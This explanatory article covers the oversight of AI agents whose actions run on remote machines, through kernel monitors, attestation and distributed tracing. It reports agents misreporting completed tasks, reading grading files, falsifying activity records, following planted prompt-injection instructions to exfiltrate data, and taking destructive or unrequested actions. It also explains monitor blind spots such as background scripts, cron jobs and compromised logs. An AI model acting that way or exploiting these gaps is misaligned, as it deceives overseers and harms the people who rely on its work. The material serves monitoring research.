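# Overseeing AI agents when their actions run on other machines

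## Agents, monitors and the ways work leaves a machine

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools let it run commands, edit files, send requests to web services and pass work to other programs. A monitor is a person or program that reads records of an agent's activity to detect, explain or stop unwanted actions. In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs on the same machine where the monitor has its sensors, called the monitored host.

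That arrangement works while the agent's actions stay on the machine, but often they don't. An agent can log in to a second computer, ask a cloud provider to delete a server, or hand part of its task to an agent at another company. Each is a boundary crossing, the point where an agent's action causes work on a machine where the monitor has no sensors. The monitor can read the request, but any record of its effects is elsewhere, if one exists.

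In some widely reported agent accidents, a command run on one machine did damage on others. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `terraform destroy` and removed DataTalks.Club's production systems, which were hosted on a cloud provider's servers.

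Engineers who run ordinary distributed software faced this gap long before AI agents did, and they have partial remedies: tracing requests between machines, tracking where data came from, recording who authorised what, keeping logs in which later changes can be detected, and collecting hardware-signed statements of what software a machine loaded. How much any of these helps with an agent depends on which guarantee the overseer wants and what the overseer is willing to assume about the agent and the remote machine.

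### From model output to effect

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program, which is ordinary software, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. The request is only text that names a tool, such as the shell, and gives its arguments, such as a command and the directory to run it in. The agent program reads this text and starts a process on the local machine. It then appends the process's output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message.

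The model's output triggers a tool call, the tool call starts a process, and the process produces an effect. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the machine, while its closing message mostly signals that the turn is over. That message can also be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 red-teaming study that gave agents email accounts, chat access and a file system in a live laboratory, reports cases in which agents declared tasks complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

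### Four places to make a record

The transcript is the record closest to the model. It contains the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and it is the only record that includes the agent's stated reasons. In Codex, each tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it, so a monitor can match results to calls. But a transcript holds only what came back to the agent, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an agent may be unable to observe all the logs of the code it executes. Long runs also lose detail. When a Codex conversation passes a size limit, the program replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, and a monitor that reads only the model's current input will miss whatever was dropped.

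A second way to monitor an agent is through the host's operating system. A sensor in the kernel can record which processes started, which files they opened and which connections they made, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. For a remote login, it can show that the program `ssh` ran and connected to a certain address, but not which commands then ran at that address.

Sensors on the network between the machines record the addresses, times and volumes of traffic, but encryption normally hides the contents. A company can see the contents of tool calls by sending them through a gateway, which can record or refuse them. It can't do either for calls that take another route.

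The records closest to an action's effect are those of the service that receives the request, such as the SSH server's logs on the remote machine, the cloud provider's audit log or the other agent's transcript. However, somebody else may own that service, and its records may identify the requester only by a credential, which several agents and people may share.

Whichever point one picks, whether anyone could have altered the record afterwards is a separate question. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording agent runs and distinguished how a record is made from how it is protected against modification. It found little reporting of protected records. The research offers more guidance on what to record than on why a sceptical reader should believe the record later.

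### Three kinds of crossing

Crossings differ in who owns the far machine, whether the work outlives the connection, and what comes back.

| | Remote shell | API call | Delegated job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the far machine | Often the same person or company | A service provider | Often another company |
| Work after the connection closes | Only if someone starts it that way | Yes, for jobs the service queues | Usually possible |
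| What comes back | Printed output, perhaps an exit status | A status code and a reply | Task states and a finished product |

SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard way to get a command line on another computer. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines a session as the remote execution of a program. The client sends a command as text, the server on the other machine starts it, and the program's output comes back through an encrypted tunnel. The protocol recommends but does not require that the server also return the exit status, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed, so the client may not receive it.

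A program started this way may die when the session closes. The Linux manual page *nohup(1)* describes the usual way round that, a command that runs another command so that it ignores the hangup signal. If the program's output would have gone to a terminal, `nohup` appends it to a file instead, and that file sits on the far machine. (Some Linux systems have a login setting that kills leftover processes anyway, so a monitor can't tell from the command alone whether the work survived.)

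An accident in 2024 shows how much an agent can change through a remote shell. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was using an agent made of Anthropic's Claude and a wrapper that let it run shell commands and see their output. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he says he asked it to log in over SSH to his desktop, whose address on the local network he didn't know. He then left his laptop and forgot about the agent. Ten minutes later he found that it had located the desktop, logged in, looked at the system information and begun upgrading software, including the Linux kernel. It then edited the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. He was amused enough by then to let it continue, and the desktop ended up unable to boot.

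Ezell and colleagues use the case to show the part tools play in agent incidents. Visibility was fairly good, because the commands and their output came back to the laptop and Shlegeris could reconstruct what happened. He could also have stopped the agent, but didn't. The laptop could not have recorded the outcome of the next restart, because that happened on the desktop after the last useful output had come back.

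When an agent makes an API call (a request to a web service), the work runs on a machine that belongs to the provider, and the customer holds only an account and a key. The work can finish within seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder posting as lifeof_jer describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one call to an infrastructure provider. This is one party's account, and the founder blames two vendors, but the mechanism is ordinary.

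Other calls only queue the work for later. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a status code for this, *202 Accepted*, which its definition calls "intentionally noncommittal". The server has accepted the request but may still refuse to carry it out when the time comes. HTTP cannot send a second status code later, so the caller has to check back, ideally at an address included in the first reply.

When an agent delegates a job to another agent, it sends a goal and leaves the choice of commands to the receiving agent. Even a perfect record of the request therefore does not show what the receiving agent did. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for such handovers supported by more than 150 organisations, treats the receiving agent as opaque, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026). The caller normally gets a task identifier, a series of states such as "working" and "completed", and the finished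 product, but not the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It can poll for the state, hold a stream open, or register a web address for notifications and disconnect. For a small request, the receiving agent may skip the task record and send a single message, which leaves the caller with no identifier to ask about afterwards. The "completed" state is the receiving agent's own report, so it has the weakness that *Agents of Chaos* found in such reports.

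One crossing can also lead to another. SSH can forward network connections through the far machine to a third one, and Ylonen and Lonvick specify that closing the session does not imply closing those connections. A delegated agent will often call services of its own. In both cases, the monitored host records the first hop at best.

### A running example

This hypothetical task includes all three crossings. A company runs an agent on host A and asks it to clean the customer records and publish a report. The monitor has sensors only on A.

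The agent connects over SSH to host B, which belongs to the same company and holds the records. There it uses `nohup` to start a background script that merges duplicate entries and deletes invalid ones. The session closes within seconds, but the script keeps running. Next the agent submits a batch job to cloud service C. The job will begin at 02:00 and compute the report's figures from the cleaned records. C replies that it has accepted the job. Finally the agent passes a subtask to agent D, which another company runs. D edits the shared document that will contain the report and returns the state "completed". By early evening the agent on A has written its closing message and its process has ended.

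The transcript now contains an SSH command with an exit status of zero, a job number from C and a task identifier from D. All three are accurate, but the zero came from the shell that launched the script and would have been the same if the script had crashed a minute later. If the script has a faulty rule for duplicates and deletes the records of four thousand real customers, the 02:00 job computes its figures from the customers who remain, the document presents those figures, and somebody notices the error in the morning.

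### Five guarantees

*Visibility* means that the monitor can find out what an action did on the far machine, not only what the agent asked for. Here the monitor would need B's record of the deletions, C's record of the job and D's record of its edits, none of which are in the transcript on A.

*Attribution* links an action to the agent that took it and to the delegation under which it acted. A delegation is a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. The deletions on B may appear under a user name that other programs share, and the edit to the document may appear under D's name, although the agent on A requested it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) examined a small set of eleven cases and judged seven to be fundamentally identity or authorisation failures, in which a message, a document or another agent had led the agent to take an action that no authorised person requested. In cases like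 those, a record of the action alone would not show an investigator who wanted it.

*Integrity of records* means that nobody can change an entry after its creation without detection. A log can have this property and still contain entries that were false from the start. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, according to *AI Safety* (2026).

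*Completeness* means that every action of the relevant kind has an entry. A log can have integrity without being complete. For example, B's log may never have recorded the script, even if nobody altered the log afterwards. Completeness is hard to check because an investigator can find a missing entry only by comparing the log with another record that should match it.

The last guarantee is the *ability to stop work in time*, and it comes down to a comparison of delays. Let *d* be the time from the start of the work until the monitor notices a problem, *r* the time to decide on a response, *s* the time for a stop to take effect on the far machine, and *h* the time until the harm is done. Stopping in time requires

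*d* + *r* + *s* < *h*.

For the job on C, *h* is several hours, so the company can cancel it if it notices before 02:00. For the script on B, *h* may be a minute, and for the deleted database it was nine seconds at most. *s* is not always finite. SSH can carry a stop signal to a remote program, but under the standard, systems that do not implement signals should ignore the message. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a request to cancel an A2A task works only if the far agent supports cancellation. Killing the agent on A would not stop any of the three pieces of work.

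### What to assume about the agent and the far machine

Whether a method delivers any of these guarantees depends on how the agent behaves. A *cooperative* agent does what its operator intends and keeps the requested records. It attaches the right identifiers to its requests, uses the gateway and reports results accurately. A *mistaken* agent gets something wrong, which can include its own report, without trying to evade anyone. An *adversarial* agent acts to avoid detection by taking unrecorded routes or falsifying entries. It may do this to complete its task, or because an attacker's instructions have taken it over.

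Most incidents on the public record are mistakes by the agent. In the replication study by Wang and colleagues, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker; the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that shared a database with the live site. The researchers then rebuilt incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard. Agents built on five current models made the same mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Because agents misreport their actions, the researchers used code that inspected the final state of the environment to determine whether harm had occurred.

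Those numbers are a good reason to design first for agents that make mistakes, but they don't reliably show how often agents behave adversarially. "No attacker" means that no outside person was steering the agent, so the agent itself may still have acted adversarially. Reported incidents also include only what somebody noticed, so an agent that hid its work well would not appear among them.

We also need a separate assumption about whether the far machine is honest. An *honest* machine runs the software its owner believes it runs, and its replies and logs match what happened on it. On a *compromised* machine, someone other than the owner controls the software and can make it return a false exit status or a log with missing lines. D may be honest even if the company behind it declines to share its logs.

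For B, the two assumptions are not independent, because an adversarial agent could compromise the machine itself. Shlegeris's agent had enough rights on his desktop to replace the kernel and edit the boot configuration, and it did so by mistake. An adversarial agent with the same rights on B could replace the software that writes B's logs, so a machine that was honest when the session opened could be compromised by the time anyone reads them. On C the agent holds only an API key, and on D's machine it has no account, so it would have to find a security flaw first. An overseer who wants to rely on B's records against an adversarial agent therefore has to limit the agent's rights on B before it logs in, or get the records off the machine before the agent can reach them.

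## What a monitor on one host can and cannot see

The company in the running example fully controls host A, so it can install any sensors it likes there. Researchers have recently built tools that record nearly everything an agent does on its own machine, including much that a transcript leaves out. But these tools cannot record the script on B, the job on C or the edits by D.

### Watching an agent from the kernel

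An agent's own log is a weak basis for oversight, because the agent program writes it and because one shell command can start other programs that the log doesn't record. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects evidence at the operating system's kernel, which carries out every request to open a file or a connection, and at the encrypted link to the model. The agent has to pass through both.

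Their tool uses eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a facility for loading small programs into a running Linux kernel. The kernel first checks that such a program will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't. An administrator can then attach the program to an event, and it runs every time the event occurs. AgentSight works in five steps:

1. An eBPF program notes whenever the agent's process starts another process and builds a family tree of them. The kernel discards events from processes outside the tree, which keeps the volume manageable.
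2. Further probes record the system calls of processes in the tree. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as `execve` to run a program, `openat2` to open a file or `connect` to open a network connection.
3. Another eBPF program attaches to two functions in the encryption library, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. Text enters the first just before encryption and leaves the second just after decryption, so the probe can copy prompts and replies in readable form without a proxy.
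4. A program outside the kernel joins the two streams. It looks for system calls by the agent's descendants, for calls that follow a model reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear both in the reply and in the call.
5. A second language model reads the joined trace and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with the tool and three times without. The tool added 3.4% to the time for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, made a similar comparison with five runs per task and measured increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

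Zheng and colleagues also describe three case studies. In one, an agent had to build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and its second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In another, the tool caught a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. The last case, with six coding agents working on one repository, produced 3,153 merged events and showed that some agents were delayed by files that others had locked. Zheng and colleagues give no matching set of harmless runs, so the cases show that the tool can catch such problems but not how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm.

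Live recording with eBPF needs Linux and administrator rights, according to the documentation of a later version of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*. Claude Code and some other agents carry the encryption library inside their own program file, so AgentSight has to find the library's functions there. This approach doesn't work for the code editor Cursor, so AgentSight instead reads the editor's own session files and therefore relies on a log that the agent program wrote.

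### Recording a run in a disposable machine

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) run the agent in a small virtual machine that starts from the same disk image each time. The Linux audit system records the system calls made by the agent and every process it starts, and a network recorder logs the hosts they contact. For security tests, another program checks the calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. Unlike AgentSight, AgentSpy does not match actions to model replies, but its findings don't depend on a second model's judgement, and each alert lists the rule, the call and the process.

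The record can be far more detailed than the transcript. In a citation-checking task, code that appeared as a single action in the transcript connected to the bibliographic service Crossref 35 times. In another example, a malicious script called `sync_cache.sh` appeared in the transcript as one successful tool call, but the system calls showed a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an unfamiliar server.

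Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. All three runs passed the task's tests in 88 combinations of task and model. In 16 of these (18%), the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six of those 16 it had read the files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88 (17%), it had reached the result without some or all of the guidance that came with the task.

The security test ran five kinds of attack five times each, with every attack planted in a package of instructions for the agent. The agent carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. The rules raised no alarm in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour, which included 25 control runs. The four misses were all the same attack, in which a script added a malicious address to the settings of Git, a version control program. The change does harm only when the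 agent later sends code to that address. The recorder could capture the change, but no rule treated it as suspicious.

Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, but they point out that ten runs per condition were enough to detect only a large one. The standard deviation across runs of the same task was between 7% and 85% of the median time. The overhead figures for AgentSight come from three or five runs, so this variation is a reason not to rely too much on their exact values. Recording does seem to add little time compared with the ordinary variation in how long the agent takes.

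### From every system call to every effect

Zheng and colleagues call one of their design principles "comprehensiveness": monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved. Bühler and colleagues say more cautiously that their evidence is complete "at this boundary". It is tempting to conclude that a monitor with such a record knows everything the agent did. The argument would run as follows:

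- **Premise one:** Every effect of the agent begins with a system call on its host.
- **Premise two:** The record of a system call reveals its effect.
- **Conclusion:** A monitor with a record of every system call knows every effect.

Premise one largely holds for work that the agent starts on the host. An ordinary program must go through the kernel to write to the disk or the network card, whether the model requested the action directly or it came from a script launched by other scripts. Most exceptions are limits of particular sensors. For example, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists memory-mapped files among the things its kernel monitor misses. A program can change these files without making a system call for each change. An agent with control of the kernel could also switch the sensor off.

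AgentSight can also miss actions on the monitored host because it tracks only the agent and its descendants. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that adds a malicious script to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. The agent exits, and an hour later cron starts the script. The script's system calls all happen on the monitored host, but AgentSight discards them because cron is not a descendant of the agent. Bao and colleagues' tool instead labels each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any process that later opens or runs the file. In their test, this linked the script's network connection to the exchange with the model that had led the agent to plant the script. The tool increased the running time of three tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

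This corrects the record for delayed work on one machine. But the labels exist only in that machine's kernel, so a script that the agent starts on machine B would run without a label.

The argument fails for remote work at premise two. Even on the host, a record can need interpretation, as the Git attack shows. When the work happens elsewhere, the host's system calls contain only an address and some bytes. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) notes that kernel hooks alone do not expose the method of an encrypted web request, so a request to read a record and a request to delete it can look alike. A probe that copies the text before encryption can distinguish them, but the monitor still sees only the request, because the deletion itself happens through system calls to the other machine's kernel.

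*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) expresses the missing condition as a formula. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as requested. Let Eff(*S*, *a*) be the set that *a* actually produces when the system is in state *S*. The monitor's partial view of the system is sufficient only if

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

which means that the action does nothing beyond the verified request. For the script on B, *S* includes the customer table. The monitor on A has no access to that table, so it can guarantee the condition only by reading the request very broadly, as permission to delete any customer at all.

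### Two executions with the same records

A standard argument from distributed computing shows that better sensors on A would not solve this problem. Suppose the script on B treats two customers with the same surname and postcode as duplicates. In execution *e*₁, all such pairs are duplicates, and the clean-up goes well. In execution *e*₂, the table also contains four thousand people who share a surname and postcode with a relative, and the script deletes them.

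The agent hasn't looked at the table, so it sends the same command in both cases. B starts the script in the background, returns an exit status of zero, closes the session and sends nothing more to A. We can therefore choose the two executions so that everything on A is the same in both, including the times and sizes of the messages.

Write *R*(*e*) for A's records of an execution and *V* for the monitor's verdict, which depends only on those records. Then

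if *R*(*e*₁) = *R*(*e*₂), then *V*(*R*(*e*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*e*₂)).

If the monitor approves both executions, it misses the loss of four thousand customers, and if it rejects both, it raises a false alarm about a successful clean-up. A more capable model as the monitor would not help, because it would receive the same input. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026), a paper on constructing distributed programs automatically, relies on the same rule that a process must produce the same output whenever its local view is the same, even where a process with a view of the whole system would have to behave differently.

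Randomising its verdict doesn't help the monitor. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) gives the usual definition, that a party cannot distinguish two executions if it goes through the same sequence of local states in both, and then generalises it to cover probabilities. In the simple case here, suppose the monitor raises an alarm with probability *p* when it sees these records. Its chance of a false alarm in *e*₁ is *p*, and its chance of missing the damage in *e*₂ is 1 − *p*. These add up to one whatever *p* is, so the monitor is no better at telling the two executions apart than a coin toss.

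The argument applies only when A's records are the same. If the script had run in the foreground and printed how many customers it deleted, the records would differ and a monitor could use the difference. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, view communication as the act that changes a distributed system's state of knowledge. In their terms, A would have to receive another message before a monitor there could tell the cases apart.

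The company could ask B for the number of customers before and after the clean-up. If B is honest, a drop of 4,600 where the company expected 600 would reveal the problem, but a count would not catch a script that deleted the expected number of customers but chose the wrong ones. If B is compromised, it can send the count it would have sent in *e*₁, and the records match again. A further message then helps only if it contains something B cannot forge. Attestation, a hardware-backed statement of what software a machine loaded, is meant to provide this.

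### What host A holds about B, C and D

Suppose the company uses everything described above on A: kernel sensors, probes that read traffic before encryption, and a full transcript. If none of it fails, the company has the following.

| | Script on B | Job on C | Subtask at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The command, plus the script's text if the agent wrote it on A | The job definition | The goal, in ordinary language |
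| Traffic | B's address, times and byte counts | C's address, times and byte counts | D's address, times and byte counts |
| Reply | Exit status zero | A job number | A task identifier and "completed" |
| Missing from A | The deleted records, the script's later output, any crash | Whether the job ran, the data it read, the figures it computed | D's tool calls and its edits to the document |

The way the agent uses SSH determines how much of the request to B the kernel sensors capture. Ylonen and Lonvick define separate messages for running a single command and for opening a shell. If the agent runs `ssh` with the command as an argument, A's process record contains the full text. If it opens a shell first, the arguments may show only the destination, and the commands then travel inside SSH's own encryption, where probes on `SSL_write` don't capture them. The transcript still contains those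 commands because the model wrote them. But if a command starts a script already on B, A may have only the script's name.

For C, the probes have to cover the encryption code of whichever program submits the job. Otherwise, the monitor has to rely on the transcript for the contents. Either way, the monitor gets no information after C's reply, and nothing on A changes when the job starts at 02:00.

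The A2A protocol deliberately keeps the receiving agent opaque, so better sensors on A would not reveal more about D. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this opacity as a benefit because it helps protect private data and intellectual property. A company that wants to keep its own agents private has the same reason to withhold D's records from a customer.

A monitor on A can still catch traffic to destinations the agent has no reason to contact. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine. It uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A rule that permits only listed destinations would flag that upload. The same rule would allow every connection in the running example, because the agent must connect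 to B, C and D to do its task.

### How much a request proves

The agent's reasoning is normally available on its own host but not on the far machines. If the model wrote that it would skip a backup to save time, that sentence is in the transcript on A but not in B's logs. OpenAI monitors its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But whoever runs the agent can't always read its reasoning, because some model providers return it encrypted, as Bühler and colleagues note. AgentSight's probes would not remove this encryption, which is separate from the connection's.

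A request also comes before its effect. The harm on B may take a minute, so a monitor that waits for evidence of deletions will probably be too late. A monitor that reads requests could refuse any background deletion without a backup. It would block *e*₁ along with *e*₂, but the company might reasonably accept delaying a good clean-up to prevent the harm.

However, a request is weaker evidence of what happened than a record of the effect. The remote machine may reject the request, run it hours later, or apply it to data nobody has checked. The wording can also mislead, as with the script that was labeled a cache update but uploaded private keys.

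Replies from the far machine fill only part of this gap. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) followed 51 security effects through agent software to see how far each remained identifiable. Four left no trace in the tool's result. Another 15 left a trace that was lost before the result reached the model, for example because the agent program had redacted a field or converted an image. Someone reading only the model's input would therefore have missed 19 of the 51 effects, or 37%. A monitor that keeps the raw tool results would miss fewer. These effects came from software vulnerabilities, so the percentage may be quite different for ordinary mistakes such as the faulty rule for duplicates.

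### The same sensors on the far host

The company could install sensors on the machines where the work happens, but the operator of each machine would have to agree, because eBPF probes need administrator rights. C is unlikely to agree if it runs many customers' jobs on the same machines. eunomia-bpf warns that AgentSight's recordings can include prompts, replies, file paths and network destinations, and a sensor in a shared kernel could collect these from other customers too. If the company rented a whole virtual machine from C instead of using its batch service, it would normally have administrator rights and could install the sensors itself. On D's machine, sensors would expose what the protocol is meant to keep private, so the company will probably have to rely on only the records D's owner agrees to share.

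B belongs to the company, so the company can install sensors there. They could record the script's processes, the files it opened and the output it wrote after the SSH session closed. The company can trust these sensors, like B's own logs, only while the agent lacks administrator rights on B. Cui and colleagues make a similar assumption for their tool.

Even then, system calls may not identify the missing customers. If the records are in a database, the calls show the database program writing blocks of data to its own files, but not which rows the script removed. The company needs the database's own log, or a comparison with a backup, to identify those rows.

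The company would also have to connect what it finds on B with the agent on A. AgentSight's methods for doing this mostly don't work across machines. The script's ancestor on B is the SSH server, and no process tree spans both hosts. A half-second matching window is too short for a script that keeps running in the background. The command text might match, but two agents could have sent the same command under the same user name. To tell them apart reliably, the request would have to include an identifier that both machines record.

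## Tracing cause and effect across machines

Distributed tracing supplies such an identifier. A program attaches it to each request, and every machine that handles the request writes it into its own records. Engineers developed the technique to find slow or broken parts of large web services. Tracing can link the script on B to the agent on A if every program along the way passes the identifier on. Without the identifier, an investigator often has only timestamps, which are a poor guide to what caused what.

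### Why clock times are not enough

Suppose machine A logs the agent's SSH command at 17:01:00 and machine B logs the first deletion at 16:58:30. B's clock may just be a few minutes slow, so the command could still have come before the deletion. But if an investigator merges the logs and sorts them by time, the deletion will come first and the agent will seem to have had nothing to do with it.

In 1978, Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clock. He models a distributed system as a set of processes that exchange messages. Each process is a sequence of events, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event. He writes *a* → *b* when event *a* happened before event *b*, and three conditions settle when that is so:

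1. Within a single process, every event happened before the ones that follow it.
2. A message's departure happened before its arrival.
3. The order carries through chains, so *a* → *b* and *b* → *c* together give *a* → *c*.

The relation orders no other pairs of events. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport interprets *a* → *b* to mean that *a* could have affected *b*, and concurrency to mean that neither event could have affected the other.

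Let *c* be the sending of the SSH command, *r* its arrival at B and *k* the first deletion. Then *c* → *r* by the second condition. If we treat the start of the script as a message from the SSH server to the script, *r* → *k* as well, so *c* → *k* whatever the two clocks show. Let *m* be the agent's closing message on A. The script sends nothing back to A, so *k* and *m* are concurrent even if they are an hour apart, and the closing message can't reflect what the script deleted.

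Lamport also describes a counter that respects this order. Each process increases its counter between events and puts the current value on every message it sends. The receiver then moves its own counter past the value on the message. If *C*(*x*) is the counter's value at event *x*, then

if *a* → *b*, then *C*(*a*) < *C*(*b*).

The converse doesn't hold, because concurrent events also get numbers and one of them will often be lower. An investigator can therefore use the counters to rule out a cause but not to establish one.

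More accurate clocks have the same limit. Lamport puts the rate error of a typical crystal clock at no more than about one part in a million, or 0.09 seconds a day, and machines can correct for it by synchronising with each other. But suppose another program on B also removes duplicates and happens to run two seconds after the agent's command arrives. Perfect clocks would order the events correctly but would not show which program the agent had started. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* also points out that many events on a busy system may share a timestamp.

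Lamport's order covers only the messages that the system records. In his example, someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may place the second request before the first because it has no record of the call. A shared document can cause the same problem for agents. If D writes a figure into the report and another agent reads it there, a record of the requests between agents won't connect the two actions.

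### From task identifiers to spans

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to work out which records belong to one request. Some tools infer it statistically from the pattern of messages, which requires a lot of data but no changes to the programs. Others tag every record with an identifier, which requires changing the programs. The agent's clean-up happens only once, which provides little data for statistical inference, so an overseer will usually want the identifier.

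*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) puts a task identifier into the request. Each program or network device that handles the request copies the identifier into any further requests that result, and writes a report naming the current operation and the one before it. Anyone who has all the reports can rebuild the tree of operations. The reports travel separately from the request, so they aren't lost if it fails. In one test, the researchers crashed a relay program between a sender and a receiver. The tree contained a report from the networking library on the relay's machine but none from the relay or anything after it, which showed where the fault was.

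Fonseca and colleagues designed X-Trace for requests that cross organisations. Each organisation keeps the reports from its own machines and decides who may read them. The shared identifier lets organisations compare reports if they choose to. D's owner could likewise keep its reports private and still find the right ones if the company asked about a particular task.

Dapper, Google's tracing system, organises a trace as a tree of spans. A span is one timed operation, with a name, start and end times, its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that caused it. The root span has no parent, and all spans in a trace share a trace identifier. The span for a call between machines usually contains times from both. Because a request must leave the caller before it reaches the server, and the reply must leave the server before it reaches the caller, Dapper's analysis tools can put limits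 on the server's times.

The same reasoning corrects the timestamps in the example. Suppose A sent the SSH command at 17:01:00 and got the exit status back at 17:01:02, while B logged the command's arrival at 16:58:20. B's clock must then be between 2 minutes 40 seconds and 2 minutes 42 seconds slow. The deletion that B logged at 16:58:30 therefore happened at about 17:01:10, after the command.

Sigelman and colleagues got nearly all of Google's programs to produce spans by changing a few shared libraries. Only 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed extra work by their developers. A small number of programs used other communication libraries and did not support tracing. The approach depended on Google's software being uniform. An agent with a shell is much harder to trace, because it can write new scripts and run whatever is installed on the machine.

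A tree also allows each span only one parent, but some work has several causes. Fonseca and colleagues give the example of a controller that sends out many jobs and waits for all of them. Sigelman and colleagues found that when a program combined several requests into one disk write, Dapper attributed the write to only one of them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tracing libraries and formats, handles this with links. A link connects a span to a related span that isn't its parent and may belong to a different trace. A job that processes ten queued requests together can link to all ten.

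### A traceparent header, field by field

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines how an HTTP request carries these identifiers. The main header looks like this:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | The version of the format |
| trace-id | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 16 bytes that identify the whole trace and stay the same from machine to machine |
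| parent-id | `b7ad6b7169203331` | 8 bytes that identify the caller's current span and change with each new span |
| trace-flags | `01` | Eight on-off switches, of which only the last has a meaning: the caller may have recorded this request |

A companion header, `tracestate`, has room for up to 32 entries in which tracing products can put data of their own.

In the running example, the agent program on A creates the trace identifier when the task begins and opens a root span for the whole task. For the SSH command it opens a child span, `b7ad6b7169203331`, and sends the value above. The script on B opens its own span, say `00f067aa0ba902b7`, and records `b7ad6b7169203331` as the parent. If the script then calls a web service to look up postcodes, it keeps the trace identifier and puts its own span in the third field:

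`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

A tracing program that receives no header, or one it can't parse, starts a new trace that contains no reference to the old one.

### Getting the identifier across each crossing

SSH doesn't use HTTP headers. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specification, which the project marks as stable, offers a substitute for command-line tools and batch jobs. It puts the same value in an environment variable, a named setting that a process can pass to the programs it starts. SSH can send such variables, but in OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, the client's settings must list `TRACEPARENT` under `SendEnv` and the server's must list it under `AcceptEnv`. The server accepts almost no variables by default, and the client gets no error message when the server drops one. The agent program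 can instead set the variable in the command itself, just before `nohup`, which requires no change to B's settings.

The script then keeps the variable after the session closes, but it also has to use it. An ordinary shell script creates no spans, so the company would need a wrapper that reads the variable, opens a span and sends it to a collector elsewhere. To connect individual deletions with the trace, the script would have to pass the identifier to the database, for example in a comment on each statement that the database logs. Commands the model improvises are harder to cover. They may inherit the variable, but `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, won't turn it into a header.

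A job queue has to store the identifier with the job, because the scheduler starts the job in a fresh environment, hours after the program that submitted it has exited. Dapper solved a smaller version of this problem inside single programs. When a program put off some work, Dapper's library stored the trace identifiers with that work and restored them when it ran.

For the job on C, a header on the submission may not get past C's front end. The company would do better to put `TRACEPARENT` in the job definition, because its own code runs inside the job and can read the variable at 02:00. The job can then start a new trace linked to the submission, which avoids a single trace with a gap of several hours.

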